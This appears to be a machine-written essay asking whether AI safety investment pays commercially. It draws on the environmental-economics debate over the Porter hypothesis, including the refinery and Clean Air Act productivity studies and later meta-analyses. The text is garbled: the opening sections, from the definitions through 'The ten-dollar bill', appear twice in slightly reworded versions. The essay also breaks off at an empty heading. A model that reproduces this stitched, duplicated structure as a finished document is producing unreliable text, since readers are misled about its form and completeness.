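# Does investment in AI safety pay off commercially for the firms that make it?

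## The question and the three versions of the Porter hypothesis

AI safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and delayed revenue that a company gives up to make its AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, training it to refuse harmful requests, watching for misuse after release, and holding back a product while engineers fix a known fault. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make the biggest decisions about this investment. If it increases their revenue, reduces their losses or improves their products, they have a reason to make it without any law. Otherwise, it puts a careful company at a disadvantage to a careless one unless a law binds both. Economists have debated a very similar problem about pollution since the early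 1990s, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from that debate.

People who say that safety pays may mean that a firm earns more by investing in safety voluntarily, that a mandate (a legal requirement to meet a safety standard) leaves the firms it binds better off, or that firms pursuing profit will supply as much safety as society needs. The first claim can be true when the other two are false. A company can make money on a modest safety programme, lose money under a law that demands a large one, and in both cases expose the public to more risk than the public would accept.

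The claim about society involves externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and so are not reflected in the firm's profit. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to cheat a pensioner out of her savings, her loss affects the AI company's profit only if a court holds the company liable or the story drives customers away. Externalities can also be good, as when a developer publishes a training method that makes its rivals' models safer. Private and social returns can differ greatly. According to IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions*, productivity tends to fall at firms under environmental rules, but the same rules have had enormous benefits in lives saved and illnesses averted. Someone can therefore defend a safety rule without showing that it is profitable.

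### Porter's claim

The traditional view among economists was that a rule against pollution must cost the polluter money. A technical standard narrows the firm's choice of equipment, and a tax or permit puts a price on emissions that used to be free. In 1991 Michael Porter, a Harvard Business School professor, published a one-page essay in *Scientific American* that took the other side. As the Environmental Law Institute quotes it, Porter wanted to discard the "Chicken Little mind set" that regulation inevitably leads to costs. Many of his colleagues thought the idea ridiculous, according to Badger, in *Rules That Improve the Business Environment?*

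Four years later, Porter and van der Linde (1995) made the full argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. They claimed that well-designed standards can trigger innovation that repays some or all of the cost of complying, and sometimes more, and they called this repayment an innovation offset. A factory has usually paid for whatever goes up its chimney or into the river, so emissions are a sign of wasted material, and a firm that has to cut them may also cut waste. When Dow Chemical had to close some wastewater ponds, it redesigned a process at a cost of 250,000 dollars and saved 2.4 million dollars a year. The Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker facing closure over its discharges, spent 220,000 dollars on a system that recycled its plating water, when a conventional treatment plant would have cost about 500,000. It then saved more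 than 115,000 dollars a year, and the cleaner water gave better plating with fewer rejects.

Porter and van der Linde think it takes a regulator to bring this about mostly because firms have limited attention. Firms have many possible improvements to choose from and little time, and few had ever measured what they threw away. One producer of organic chemicals believed it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. A rule forces firms to look for improvements, makes the return on a cleaner process more certain, puts pressure on complacent organisations, and stops rivals from gaining ground by doing nothing during the change-over. They thought strict rules worked better than lax ones because a firm can satisfy a lax rule by adding a filter to the old process, while a strict rule may push it to redesign the process.

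Their evidence was a collection of cases, and they admitted in a footnote that no number of cases proves the general point. Their broadest data came from a study of 29 chemical plants by INFORM, an environmental research organisation, which found that only one of 181 changes that reduced waste at its source raised net costs. But the plants had chosen to make these changes, and they named the cost of waste disposal as their motive more often than regulation. The figure does not show what regulation as a whole cost the same plants.

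Some AI faults resemble the wasted material in Porter's argument about pollution. A model that invents facts or leaks a customer's data is a worse product, and the customer gains when the developer fixes it. But a model that would give a rare malicious user real help with a weapon is no worse for anyone else who uses it, and may even be slightly more useful. Porter's physical argument gives little reason to expect a commercial gain from fixing this second kind of fault.

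### Weak, narrow and strong

Many researchers studied the hypothesis, but part of the trouble was that they were testing different things. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, Jaffe and Palmer (1997) complained that it was unclear exactly what the hypothesis was, and separated three versions that researchers still use.

The weak version holds that regulation increases the kind of innovation it targets, which implies nothing about profit. Jaffe and Palmer pointed out that a firm that already makes the most of its options cannot gain from losing some of them. If *X* is the set of everything the firm could do and *R* is the smaller set that the rule permits, the highest profit in *R* is at most the highest profit in *X*. The firm will innovate to reduce its loss, but the research costs more than it brings in.

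The narrow version, as stated in *New Insights on the Porter Hypothesis* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2009), is that flexible rules give firms more incentive to innovate than rules that prescribe a technology. *The Porter Hypothesis Revisited* (Wagner, 2003) compared the main instruments on this point and rated taxes and tradable permits above fixed emission limits. A firm gains nothing by cutting emissions below a fixed limit, but a firm that pays for every tonne saves money on each tonne it removes. For AI, the equivalent contrast would be between a law that lists the tests a developer must run and a law that makes the developer pay for the harm its models do.

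The strong version holds that the induced innovation more than repays the cost of complying, so regulated firms end up better off. It drops the assumption that firms find every profitable opportunity. Jaffe and Palmer noted that people had read it as a promise of a free lunch, or even a "paid lunch", in which a rule is worth having for its effect on business alone and the environmental gain is an additional benefit.

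The weak version has fared best in tests on environmental rules. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Porter Hypothesis*, reviewed 84 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that researchers confirmed the weak version most often and rejected the other two much more often. A larger review of 1,035 publications, *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, also found support for the weak version and shaky evidence for the strong one, but it reported consistent support for the narrow version. The reviews may differ on the narrow version because they chose different papers or counted different things as tests.

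Suppose a law requires an AI company to test each model against a demanding standard, at a cost of 10 million dollars a year. While building the tests, the engineers find a way to catch ordinary faults earlier, which saves 6 million dollars a year in repairs and refunds. The weak version of the hypothesis is true in this case because the law has produced an innovation, but the strong version is false because the company is still 4 million dollars a year worse off. If the saving were 12 million dollars instead, the company would gain 2 million a year and the strong version would also be true. We would then have to explain why the company had not already built the tests.

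The same figures can separate the three claims about safety and profit. Suppose the first 2 million dollars of testing brings in half of the 6 million dollar saving, and the remaining 8 million brings in the other half. Without a mandate, a well-run company spends only the first 2 million and makes a profit of 1 million. Voluntary safety investment is therefore profitable, but the mandated programme is not. Suppose also that the remaining 8 million dollars of testing would spare outsiders 25 million dollars of harm. That testing would then yield 28 million dollars in benefits, of which the company receives only 3 million. A company that maximizes profit won't do it, but a law requiring it is a good one even though the company loses money.

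### The ten-dollar bill

A serious objection to Porter is that a profit-seeking firm will already have adopted any cleaner process that raises its profit, so a rule can only force unprofitable changes. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) made this case in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, part of an exchange with Porter and van der Linde. They accepted that offsets occur but argued that they are special cases, minuscule next to the cost of control. According to *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange, they put American spending on pollution control in 1992 at 102 billion dollars and the estimated offsets at less than 2 billion.

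They also had an explanation for the success stories: with hundreds of thousands of firms under environmental rules in the United States, it would be hard not to find some that came out ahead. Officials at Dow and three other companies from Porter and van der Linde's cases told them that environmental protection was a significant net cost, whatever the savings on particular projects. This seems to me the most damaging criticism of the original evidence, since it concerns the same firms.

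## The question and the three versions of the Porter hypothesis

AI safety investment is the money, staff and computing power a company commits, and the revenue it delays, to make its AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse after release, and delaying a product to fix a known fault. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make the biggest of these decisions. If the spending increases their revenue, reduces their losses or improves their products, they have a reason to do it without any law. If it does not, each dollar puts a careful company slightly behind a careless one, unless a law binds both. Economists have debated a very similar problem about pollution since the early 1990s,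 and most of the useful vocabulary comes from that debate.

The claim that safety pays may mean any of three things. The first is that firms that voluntarily invest in safety earn more than they otherwise would. The second is that a legal requirement to meet a safety standard (a mandate) leaves the firms it binds better off. The third is that firms pursuing their own profits will supply as much safety as society needs. The first can be true when the other two are false, since a company can profit from a modest safety programme, lose money under a law that demands a large one, and in both cases expose the public to more risk than the public would accept.

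The claim about society involves externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and that the firm's profit does not reflect. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing messages, the pensioner who loses her savings is neither the AI company's customer nor its shareholder. Her loss affects the company's profit only if a court makes the company pay or the story drives customers away. Externalities can also be good, as when a developer publishes a training method that makes its rivals' models safer. Private and social returns can differ greatly. According to IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions*, productivity tends to fall at firms under environmental rules, but the same rules have had enormous benefits in lives saved and illnesses averted. So someone can defend a safety rule without showing that it is profitable.

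### Porter's claim

Economists traditionally held that a rule against pollution must cost the polluter money, because a technical standard narrows the firm's choice of equipment and a tax or permit puts a price on emissions that used to be free. In 1991 Michael Porter, a Harvard Business School professor, disputed this in a one-page essay in *Scientific American*. He wanted to discard the "Chicken Little mind set" that regulation inevitably leads to costs, in a passage quoted by the Environmental Law Institute. Badger, in *Rules That Improve the Business Environment?*, recalls that many of his colleagues thought the idea ridiculous.

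Porter and van der Linde (1995) made the full argument four years later, in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. They claimed that well-designed standards can trigger innovation that repays some or all of the cost of complying, and sometimes more. They called this repayment an innovation offset. A factory has usually paid for the materials it discharges, so a firm that has to cut its emissions may also cut waste. When Dow Chemical had to close some wastewater ponds, it redesigned a process for 250,000 dollars and saved 2.4 million dollars a year. The Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker facing closure over its discharges, spent 220,000 dollars on a system that recycled its plating water, compared with about 500,000 for a conventional treatment plant. It then saved more than 115,000 dollars a year, and the cleaner water gave better plating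 with fewer rejects.

Porter and van der Linde argue that firms need a regulator to prompt these improvements mostly because their attention is limited. Firms have many possible improvements to choose from and little time, and few had ever measured what they threw away. One producer of organic chemicals believed it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. A rule makes firms look for such waste. It also makes the return on a cleaner process more certain, puts pressure on complacent organisations, and stops rivals from gaining ground by doing nothing during the transition. Porter and van der Linde expected more from strict rules than from lax ones, because a firm can meet a lax rule by adding a filter to the old process, while a strict rule may push it to redesign the process.

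Their evidence was a collection of cases, and they admitted in a footnote that no list of cases, however long, proves the general point. Their broadest data came from a study of 29 chemical plants by INFORM, an environmental research organisation, which found that only one of 181 changes that reduced waste at its source raised net costs. But that figure covers only changes the plants had gone ahead with, and the plants cited the cost of waste disposal more often than regulation as their motive. It also doesn't show what the whole body of rules cost the plants.

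Porter's argument about pollution fits some AI faults better than others. Inventing facts or leaking a customer's data resembles wasted material, because it makes the model a worse product and the customer gains when the developer fixes it. But a model that would give a rare malicious user real help with a weapon is no worse for its other users, so the argument from waste barely applies to that fault.

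### Weak, narrow and strong

One problem with the large literature on the hypothesis was that researchers were testing different things. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, complained that the hypothesis was ambiguous and distinguished three versions that researchers still use.

In the weak version, regulation increases the kind of innovation it targets, with no implication about profit. Jaffe and Palmer pointed out that a firm already making the most of its options cannot gain from losing some of them. If *X* is the set of everything the firm could do and *R* is the smaller set that the rule permits, then the highest profit available in *R* is at most the highest profit available in *X*. The firm will innovate to limit any loss from the rule, but it would have earned at least as much without the rule.

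The narrow version holds that flexible rules give firms more incentive to innovate than rules that prescribe a technology (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2009, *New Insights on the Porter Hypothesis*). Wagner (2003), in *The Porter Hypothesis Revisited*, ranked taxes and tradable permits above fixed emission limits on this incentive. A firm that has met a fixed limit gains nothing by going below it, whereas a firm that pays for every tonne it emits saves money on each tonne it removes. For AI, the equivalent contrast would be between a law that lists the tests a developer must run and a law that makes the developer pay for the harm its models do.

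The strong version holds that the induced innovation more than covers the cost of complying, so regulated firms end up better off. It does not assume that firms find every profitable opportunity. Jaffe and Palmer noted that people had read it as promising a free lunch, or even a "paid lunch", in which a rule would be worth having for its effect on business alone and the environmental gain would be an additional benefit.

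Tests on environmental rules have supported the weak version most. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Porter Hypothesis*, reviewed 84 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that researchers confirmed the weak version most often and rejected the other two much more often. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, a larger review of 1,035 publications, also found consistent support for the weak version and context-dependent support for the strong one, but it found the narrow version well supported too.

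An invented example shows how the weak version can be true when the strong version is false. Suppose a law requires an AI company to test each model against a demanding standard, which costs the company 10 million dollars a year. While building the tests, its engineers find a way to catch ordinary faults earlier, which saves 6 million dollars a year in repairs and refunds. The law has produced an innovation, so the weak version is true, but the company is still 4 million dollars a year worse off, so the strong version is false. If the saving were 12 million dollars instead, the company would gain 2 million a year and the strong version would be true. That would leave the question of why the company had not already built the tests.

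We can use the same figures to separate the three claims about safety and profit. Suppose that the first 2 million dollars of testing brings in half of the 6 million dollar saving and the remaining 8 million brings in the other half. Without a mandate, a well-run company spends 2 million dollars and comes out 1 million ahead. Voluntary safety investment pays, but the mandate does not. Suppose also that the remaining 8 million dollars of testing would spare outsiders 25 million dollars of harm. That testing then yields 28 million dollars, of which the company receives only 3 million. A company that maximizes profit will not do this testing, and the law is a good one even though it loses the company money.

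### The ten-dollar bill

A serious objection to the Porter hypothesis is that a profit-seeking firm will already have adopted any cleaner process that raises its profit, so a rule can only force unprofitable changes. *Tightening Environmental Standards* (Palmer, Oates and Portney, 1995) makes this case against Porter and van der Linde. It accepts that offsets occur but argues that they are special cases, minuscule next to the cost of control. *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange, gives Palmer, Oates and Portney's figures of $102 billion for American spending on pollution control in 1992 and less than $2 billion for the estimated offsets.

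They also argued that the success stories were to be expected, since with hundreds of thousands of firms under environmental rules in the United States, it would be hard not to find some that benefited financially. Officials at Dow and three other companies among Porter and van der Linde's cases said that environmental protection was a significant net cost, despite savings in some instances. This is the most damaging point in the exchange for the original evidence, because it concerns the same firms.

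Porter and van der Linde thought that firms were missing obvious opportunities to profit. Their best example was Green Lights, a programme in which the Environmental Protection Agency advised firms on saving electricity. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting projects that firms reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not undertaken them until they joined. But firms joined voluntarily, so the programme is at least as good an argument for free advice as for mandates. Porter and van der Linde also observed that industry tends to exaggerate the cost of a coming rule. Analysts had expected permits to emit sulphur dioxide to trade at 300 to 600 dollars a ton or more in the first phase of the American scheme, but they traded at 170 to 250. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts of ruinous costs, but it is not evidence for the strong version, because a positive permit price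 means that removing another ton still cost somebody money.

Researchers at Resources for the Future, the Washington think tank where Palmer and her co-authors worked, raised further doubts in *Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy*. They asked why a government agency should be better than a firm at spotting the firm's missed opportunities. Searching for improvements costs money, so a firm that stops at a sensible point will sometimes look foolish in hindsight. They also found it telling that industries seldom ask for tougher rules on themselves. Another economist, Richard Schmalensee, worried that research on compliance would displace research with a higher return. Porter and van der Linde answered that environmental spending was a small share of investment in most industries, for instance 3.3 percent in paints and coatings. Frontier developers depend on a small pool of researchers and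 on scarce computing power, so displacement may be a bigger concern for them than it was for paint makers.

### How a firm could leave money on the ground

Theorists have since built models in which the strong version can hold. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) sorts them by the kind of failure that keeps a firm from making a profitable change without regulation. In some models, the failure is inside the firm. A manager may dislike risk or change, or may put off a new process because the cost and disruption come now and the gain comes later. In another model, managers know the true cost of a new technology but exaggerate it to their superiors and keep the difference in some form, and a rule takes that advantage away. In AI, a product team whose bonuses depend on launch dates may postpone testing that would have saved its employer money the following year, and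 a rule that requires the testing helps by removing the option to postpone.

Other models assume that every firm is perfectly rational and that the market fails, for example because knowledge spills over to rivals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two AI companies can each spend 10 million dollars on a safety technique, and that each technique is worth 7 million to the company that develops it and 7 million to the other, which copies it. A company that spends alone loses 3 million. If both spend, each receives 14 million and gains 4 million. But each would do better still if only the other spent, so neither does, and a rule that binds both makes both richer. Here voluntary safety investment does not pay and a mandate does, the reverse of the testing example above. This result depends on the rule covering the companies that benefit from the spillovers. Resources for the Future noted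 that spillovers seldom stop at a national border, so a domestic rule may enrich foreign rivals just as much.

Firms can also benefit from a minimum standard when buyers cannot see quality. A customer who cannot tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one will not pay extra for care, so the careful seller cannot recover its costs. An enforced standard gives the customer a reason to believe in the quality and pay for it. Ambec and colleagues describe a related model with differentiated products and imperfect competition, in which a minimum standard for environmental quality can leave all firms better off. Labels can help as well as laws. Porter and van der Linde praised the Blue Angel, a label the German government introduced in 1977 and reserves for products that meet very strict criteria. After the label became available for oil and gas heating appliances, their emissions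 of several pollutants fell by more than 30 percent.

The remaining reply is first-mover advantage. If one country adopts a rule early and others follow, its firms have already learned to comply and can sell what they know. Porter and van der Linde cited German firms with light packaging and the American engine maker Cummins with low-emission diesels. They added, though people often forget it, that other countries must adopt similar rules. American expertise in cleaning up old waste sites was worth little abroad if no other country required the cleanup. Mulatu (2018), in *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness*, compares such models to the old case for protecting infant industries, in which a country accepts a loss now in the hope that the industry will lead later. Resources for the Future pointed out that the formal version assumes firms compete by choosing how much to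 produce, and that its result may not hold if they compete on price.

None of this establishes how often the strong version is true. A model by David Popp, which Ambec and colleagues discuss, may explain how case studies of successes and economy-wide totals could both be right even though they disagree. In the model, returns to research are very uneven, so a few projects repay their costs many times over while the average project does not recover its costs.

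### The channels through which AI safety could pay

The most obvious way for safety investment to pay off is through higher prices. Porter and van der Linde reported that firms were charging premiums for green products, and a bank or hospital might likewise pay more for a model that rarely leaks records. A buyer's willingness to pay, the most they would give for such a feature, reflects their own protection much more than the protection of strangers. The developer also gains by avoiding lawsuits, fines, breakdowns and lost customers, but it saves only the part of the harm that it would have borne itself.

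Safety work may also improve the product or the way the company makes it. 3M developed faster quality tests for batches of adhesive, which cut hazardous waste by 10 tons and saved more than 200,000 dollars a year. In AI, people usually expect making a model safer to reduce performance, speed or revenue, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. If the same training makes a model both safer and more useful, the tax is negative, and a developer needs no other reason to do the training.

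Recruitment and insurance are less direct ways for safety to pay off. Engineers who care about safety may join or stay at a company because of its safety record, so a rival would have to pay them more to hire them. Mulatu remarks that standard economics offers little guidance on the value of corporate reputation, which is one reason estimates of this channel are hard to find. An insurer can charge safer developers less if it can tell which ones they are. Porter and van der Linde mention accounting methods that count insurance and future liability as costs, and revenue from a better company image as a benefit. Ordinary accounts tend to obscure these items.

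The last channel needs a mandate, because a company that already meets a high standard gains when the law imposes that standard on competitors that do not. Jaffe and Palmer observed that firms which had already invested in cleaner technology would prosper even if only the weak version were true. The company gains at its rivals' expense, and the industry as a whole may still lose. This is also a reason to examine a large developer's request for regulation carefully.

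### How researchers test such claims

The most common method compares regulated with unregulated firms before and after a rule. In an invented example, total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs together) rises by 2 percent at the regulated plants and by 5 percent at similar unregulated plants. The estimated effect of the rule is then a loss of 3 percentage points, even though the regulated plants improved. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. The assumption fails if struggling firms successfully lobby against a rule, because then poor performance causes lax regulation. The figures also mislead when weak firms close, because the survivors' average rises even if none of them improved. The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis*, which covers 17 countries, guards against both problems. It found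 that industries near the technological frontier gained but only about a fifth of individual surviving firms did, which shows why the level of analysis matters.

The burden of a rule is also hard to measure. Many studies use compliance spending, but as Jaffe and Palmer pointed out, this depends partly on how cleverly a firm responds, so low spending may reflect a lenient rule or good engineering. Lanoie and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 companies in seven countries to trace the effects of regulation through innovation to business performance. Strict rules went with more environmental innovation, and that innovation helped business, but according to the 2010 version of Ambec and colleagues' review, the direct cost of the rules outweighed this benefit.

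A randomised trial removes much of this doubt. If a lottery decides which firms an inspector visits, the two groups differ only by chance beforehand, so a later difference between them is very probably due to the visit. Governments can assign inspections by lottery, but they almost never assign laws that way. Such a trial therefore measures the effect of added enforcement on firms already subject to the rule, not what the rule itself costs.

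Researchers measure willingness to pay with real purchases where they can and choice experiments where they cannot. In a choice experiment, people pick between versions of a product that differ in price and in some feature. If respondents split evenly between an AI assistant at 20 dollars a month and one at 23 dollars that differs only in having stronger privacy, the typical respondent values the extra privacy at about 3 dollars a month. People spend hypothetical money more freely than their own, so such an estimate is safer to read as an upper limit. The before-and-after comparison is harder to make for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a law aimed at them is likely to bind most of them at once, leaving almost no unaffected developers for comparison.

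## Air pollution rules in the United States and the productivity of factories

American air pollution rules vary by place, so economists can compare factories under strict rules with similar factories under lax ones. Two careful studies that did this with confidential Census Bureau plant records reached opposite conclusions. One found that oil refineries in Los Angeles grew more productive while the local regulator imposed some of the strictest rules in the country. The other found that factories across the United States grew less productive when their counties missed federal air standards.

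Both studies measure total factor productivity, not profit. A rule lowers a plant's productivity by making it pay for inputs that don't add to its output. Scrubbers count as capital and compliance officers as labour, but neither produces more steel or paper. For the strong version of the Porter hypothesis to hold, the rule must also lead the plant to make changes that save more than these inputs cost. The computing power an AI developer uses for safety tests is a similar cost, and the developer needs similar savings to offset it.

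### Los Angeles oil refineries

The Los Angeles area has long had some of the worst air in the United States, and its regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, adds its own rules to the state and federal ones. Berman and Bui (2001), in *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*, studied how those local rules affected the area's refineries between 1979 and 1992. With help from the regulators and a refinery engineer, they listed 11 rules and the dates when the district adopted each one, required refineries to comply and tightened it. They compared Los Angeles refineries with those in the rest of the country, and separately with those in Texas, Louisiana and the rest of California. Texas and Louisiana refine a great deal of oil under much lighter local rules.

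Each local rule cost the average refinery about $3 million in new equipment when it took effect and about $5 million more when the district tightened it. From 1986, when refineries first had to comply with the major rules, Los Angeles refineries spent about twice as large a share of their sales on running pollution controls as other refineries did. Berman and Bui estimated that the local rules cost the refineries roughly 2 percent of their annual output. If all of that spending had been unproductive, the productivity of Los Angeles refineries would have fallen by about 2 percentage points relative to other refineries.

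Productivity at Los Angeles refineries rose instead. The Census of Manufactures, which the government takes every five years, records the physical quantities and value of crude oil and fuel at each refinery, so Berman and Bui could apply the same prices to every region and year. According to the 1999 manuscript of their study, Los Angeles refineries produced 1.07 dollars of output per dollar of input in 1987 and 1.10 in 1992. The national figure fell from 1.14 to 1.12, so Los Angeles gained 5 points relative to the country. Managers and engineers told Berman and Bui that the gain came from redesigning their processes to comply. For example, they had installed burners that emit less nitrogen oxide and had begun to generate electricity from waste gases. These are innovation offsets of the kind Porter had described.

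But the estimate is very imprecise. About 40 percent of refinery inputs are missing from the 1987 census, so the figures for that year rest on a sample. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result, is 7 points, so the data are compatible with either a loss of several points or a much larger gain. Berman and Bui replied that the relative gain from 1982 to 1992 was also 5 points. The figures for those two years cover nearly every refinery in the country, so the gain over this longer period did happen. They added that only an absurdly large gain of 13 or 14 points could have passed the usual statistical test. This is a good reply to the charge that they measured the gain badly, but with so few refineries in a single area, something other than the rules may have caused it.

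The comparison also depends on the starting year. In 1977, before any of the 11 rules took effect, the productivity figure was 1.08 in Los Angeles and 1.10 nationally. By 1992 both had risen by 2 points, so the Los Angeles refineries had gained nothing on the rest of the industry. Berman and Bui note that the refineries fell behind mostly before the local rules took effect, which is a fair reason to start the comparison later. Still, the evidence that heavy spending did the refineries no lasting damage is much better than the evidence that they benefited from it.

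If the cleaner processes paid for themselves, refineries in Texas should have wanted them too. Berman and Bui offer two reasons why those refineries didn't adopt them, and the engineers they met supported both. First, a refinery may show its regulator a new technology so that the regulator will require local competitors to use it, whereas a refinery in another region would bear the cost of the equipment alone. Second, a plant that doesn't know how strict future rules will be, or how well an untested technology works, can benefit from waiting for results from Los Angeles. An AI developer that expects a safety law but doesn't know its terms has a similar reason to delay adopting even techniques that might improve its models.

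By contrast, *Environmental Regulation, Abatement, and Productivity*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that cutting pollution substantially lowered productivity in both the American refining and paper industries, although the losses slowly shrank. It used data on emissions and pollution spending at refineries and paper mills from 1974 to 2000.

### Factories in counties that missed the federal standards

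The Clean Air Act limits the concentration of several pollutants in the air. Every year the Environmental Protection Agency decides whether each county meets the limits. If a county exceeds the limit for a pollutant, it is in "nonattainment", and plants there that emit that pollutant face stricter rules. A company that wants to build or expand such a plant must achieve the lowest achievable emission rate, whatever the cost, and must offset its new emissions with larger cuts elsewhere in the county. Existing plants face separate emission limits and more inspections. Plants that do not emit the pollutant are exempt from these rules.

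Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, used this system to make three comparisons at once. They compared polluting plants with clean plants in the same county, which allows for local booms and recessions. They compared them with plants in the same industry in counties that met the standards, which allows for shocks such as the oil crises. And they compared each plant with itself in years when its county had the opposite status, which allows for permanent differences between plants. In simplified form, their equation is

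ln(*TFP*) = *plant* + *P* + *N* + *β*(*P* × *N*) + controls for region, industry and period

where *P* marks a plant in a heavily polluting industry and *N* marks a county that fails the standard. The effect of the rules is *β*, the change in productivity that occurs only where a polluter and a failing county coincide.

The comparison is convincing partly because a county's status often depended on ozone carried in by the wind. In the 1970s, the air entering the New York region often already exceeded the federal ozone standard, and nearly all of the Northeast failed to meet the standard at some point. Much of that ozone came from the Ohio Valley, so it had little to do with how well northeastern factories were doing.

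The data covered nearly 1.2 million annual records from about 189,000 plants between 1972 and 1993. Polluting plants in counties that failed air quality standards produced 2.6 percent less from the same inputs, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Greenstone and colleagues valued the lost output at about 11 billion dollars a year in 2010 prices. When they corrected for price rises and for plants that had closed, the loss grew to 4.8 percent, or about 21 billion dollars a year, which was 8.8 percent of American manufacturing profits in the period. They did not compare this loss with the benefits of cleaner air, so their figures do not show that the law was bad.

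The average combines very different effects across industries and pollutants. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17 percent of their productivity, at a cost of 9.2 billion dollars a year, most of the uncorrected national total. Makers of nonferrous metals lost 6.3 percent and rubber plants 2.4 percent, while pulp and paper mills gained 2.5 percent. The ozone rules reduced productivity the most, but the carbon monoxide rules seemed to raise it by 1.7 percent. That apparent gain came from refineries, and it disappeared when Greenstone and colleagues used a stricter definition of a heavy polluter that excluded them.

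The loss in organic chemicals fits poorly with Porter's argument, because chemical companies, including Dow, provided some of his best cases. A company may well have found the savings he described and still lost heavily from the rules as a whole.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare only refineries. Greenstone and colleagues estimated that refineries lost 0.5 percent of their productivity, which their data cannot distinguish from zero. Refineries lost 2.7 percent under the sulphur dioxide rules and gained 2.8 percent under the carbon monoxide rules. So both studies found that strict rules did little harm to refineries overall, and the large national loss comes from other industries. Refineries may be unusual because much of what they vent is fuel, which they can burn to make power once a rule requires them to capture it.

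Berman and Bui's estimated gain of 5 points in Los Angeles has a standard error of 7, so it does not rule out a loss of 2.6 percent. One study estimates a gain and the other a loss, but the two results do not contradict each other statistically.

Market power may also make refineries look more productive than they are. They generally sell within their own region, where every competitor faces the same rules, so they can all raise prices together. Greenstone and colleagues had to measure most plants' output by its sales value, which makes a refinery that charges more for the same gasoline appear more productive. Their national study may therefore understate the refineries' loss. Higher prices can explain little of the gain in Los Angeles, because Berman and Bui used fixed prices for 84 percent of inputs and 79 percent of outputs.

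A firm with market power can also become less productive without losing profit, as when a refinery charges drivers more. The estimate of 11 billion dollars in lost output equals lost profit only if plants have no influence on prices. An AI developer could likewise pass on the cost of a safety law if the law bound all its rivals, but that is harder where customers can buy a model from a company in another country.

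Closures affect the two studies differently. In failing counties, the chance that a polluting plant would close in a given year rose by 0.4 percentage points, from an average of about 3.7 percent. In Los Angeles, Berman and Bui found no evidence that the local rules had closed plants or discouraged new ones, as reported in their related paper on jobs, *Environmental Regulation and Labor Demand*. They also found that individual refineries had become more productive, so the productivity gain did not come merely from production moving to better refineries.

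### What the larger reviews found

*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 103 publications with more than 2,000 estimates of how environmental rules affect productivity or competitiveness. Positive effects were more likely in studies of states, regions and countries than in studies of plants, firms and industries. At both levels, though, the most common result was statistically insignificant, meaning that the data could not rule out an effect of zero.

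One reason is that most effects are probably small. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, a review from the London School of Economics, concluded that rules can harm trade, employment and productivity in the short run, especially in pollution- and energy-intensive industries, but that the damage is small compared with general trends in production. If a rule reduces a factory's output by 2 percent, the effect is hard to distinguish from those of changes in demand, fuel prices and management. A study will find no significant effect unless its sample is enormous, as it was for Greenstone and colleagues. The problem would be worse for a law that binds only five or six AI developers, since it could impose a serious cost that no statistical test would detect.

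The average effect of a rule can also be close to zero, even if the rule affected most firms, because gains and losses cancel out. In the OECD study, the least productive half of firms lost productivity when rules tightened, while the most productive fifth gained. Errors in measuring the rules pull estimates towards zero too.

An insignificant result is therefore weak evidence that a rule cost nothing, and even weaker evidence that it paid for itself. In *Environmental Regulation and Competitiveness*, Rubashkina, Galeotti and Verdolini (2014) tested the weak and strong versions of the Porter hypothesis on European manufacturing between 1997 and 2009. They found that regulation encouraged innovation but had no significant effect on productivity. This is consistent with innovation offsetting some of the cost of regulation, or with a cost too small to measure.

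Cohen and Tubb interpret their results as consistent with the strong version, in that strict but flexible rules can make a country more competitive over time. That finding is less useful to a company deciding whether to spend money on safety, because its shareholders don't receive the country's gains and the studies of firms and plants were less likely to find gains.

A second meta-analysis is more favourable to Porter but less reliable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Environmental Regulations and Competitiveness* (2022) found an average correlation of 0.168 between regulation and competitiveness, using one figure from each of 30 papers selected from 211. Nearly all the variation among the 30 results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average describes few of them well. The paper also wrongly concludes that regulation accounts for 16.8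 percent of the variation in competitiveness. The correct share is the square of the correlation, about 3 percent.

Later research has followed the same pattern. Lu and Pless (2025), in *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, studied a Chinese rule of the late 1990s. In the less polluting industries, productivity rose by 5 percent at regulated firms compared with unregulated ones, but it did not change in the dirtier industries. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, found that environmental taxes raised productivity in developed economies and did little in developing ones, while public spending on the environment lowered productivity in both. Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness*, found that stricter policy increased the exports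 of OECD countries between 1990 and 2020. All three found benefits from regulation, but the last two concern whole countries, and the Chinese gain came partly from firms going out of business.

### Errors that make regulation look too good

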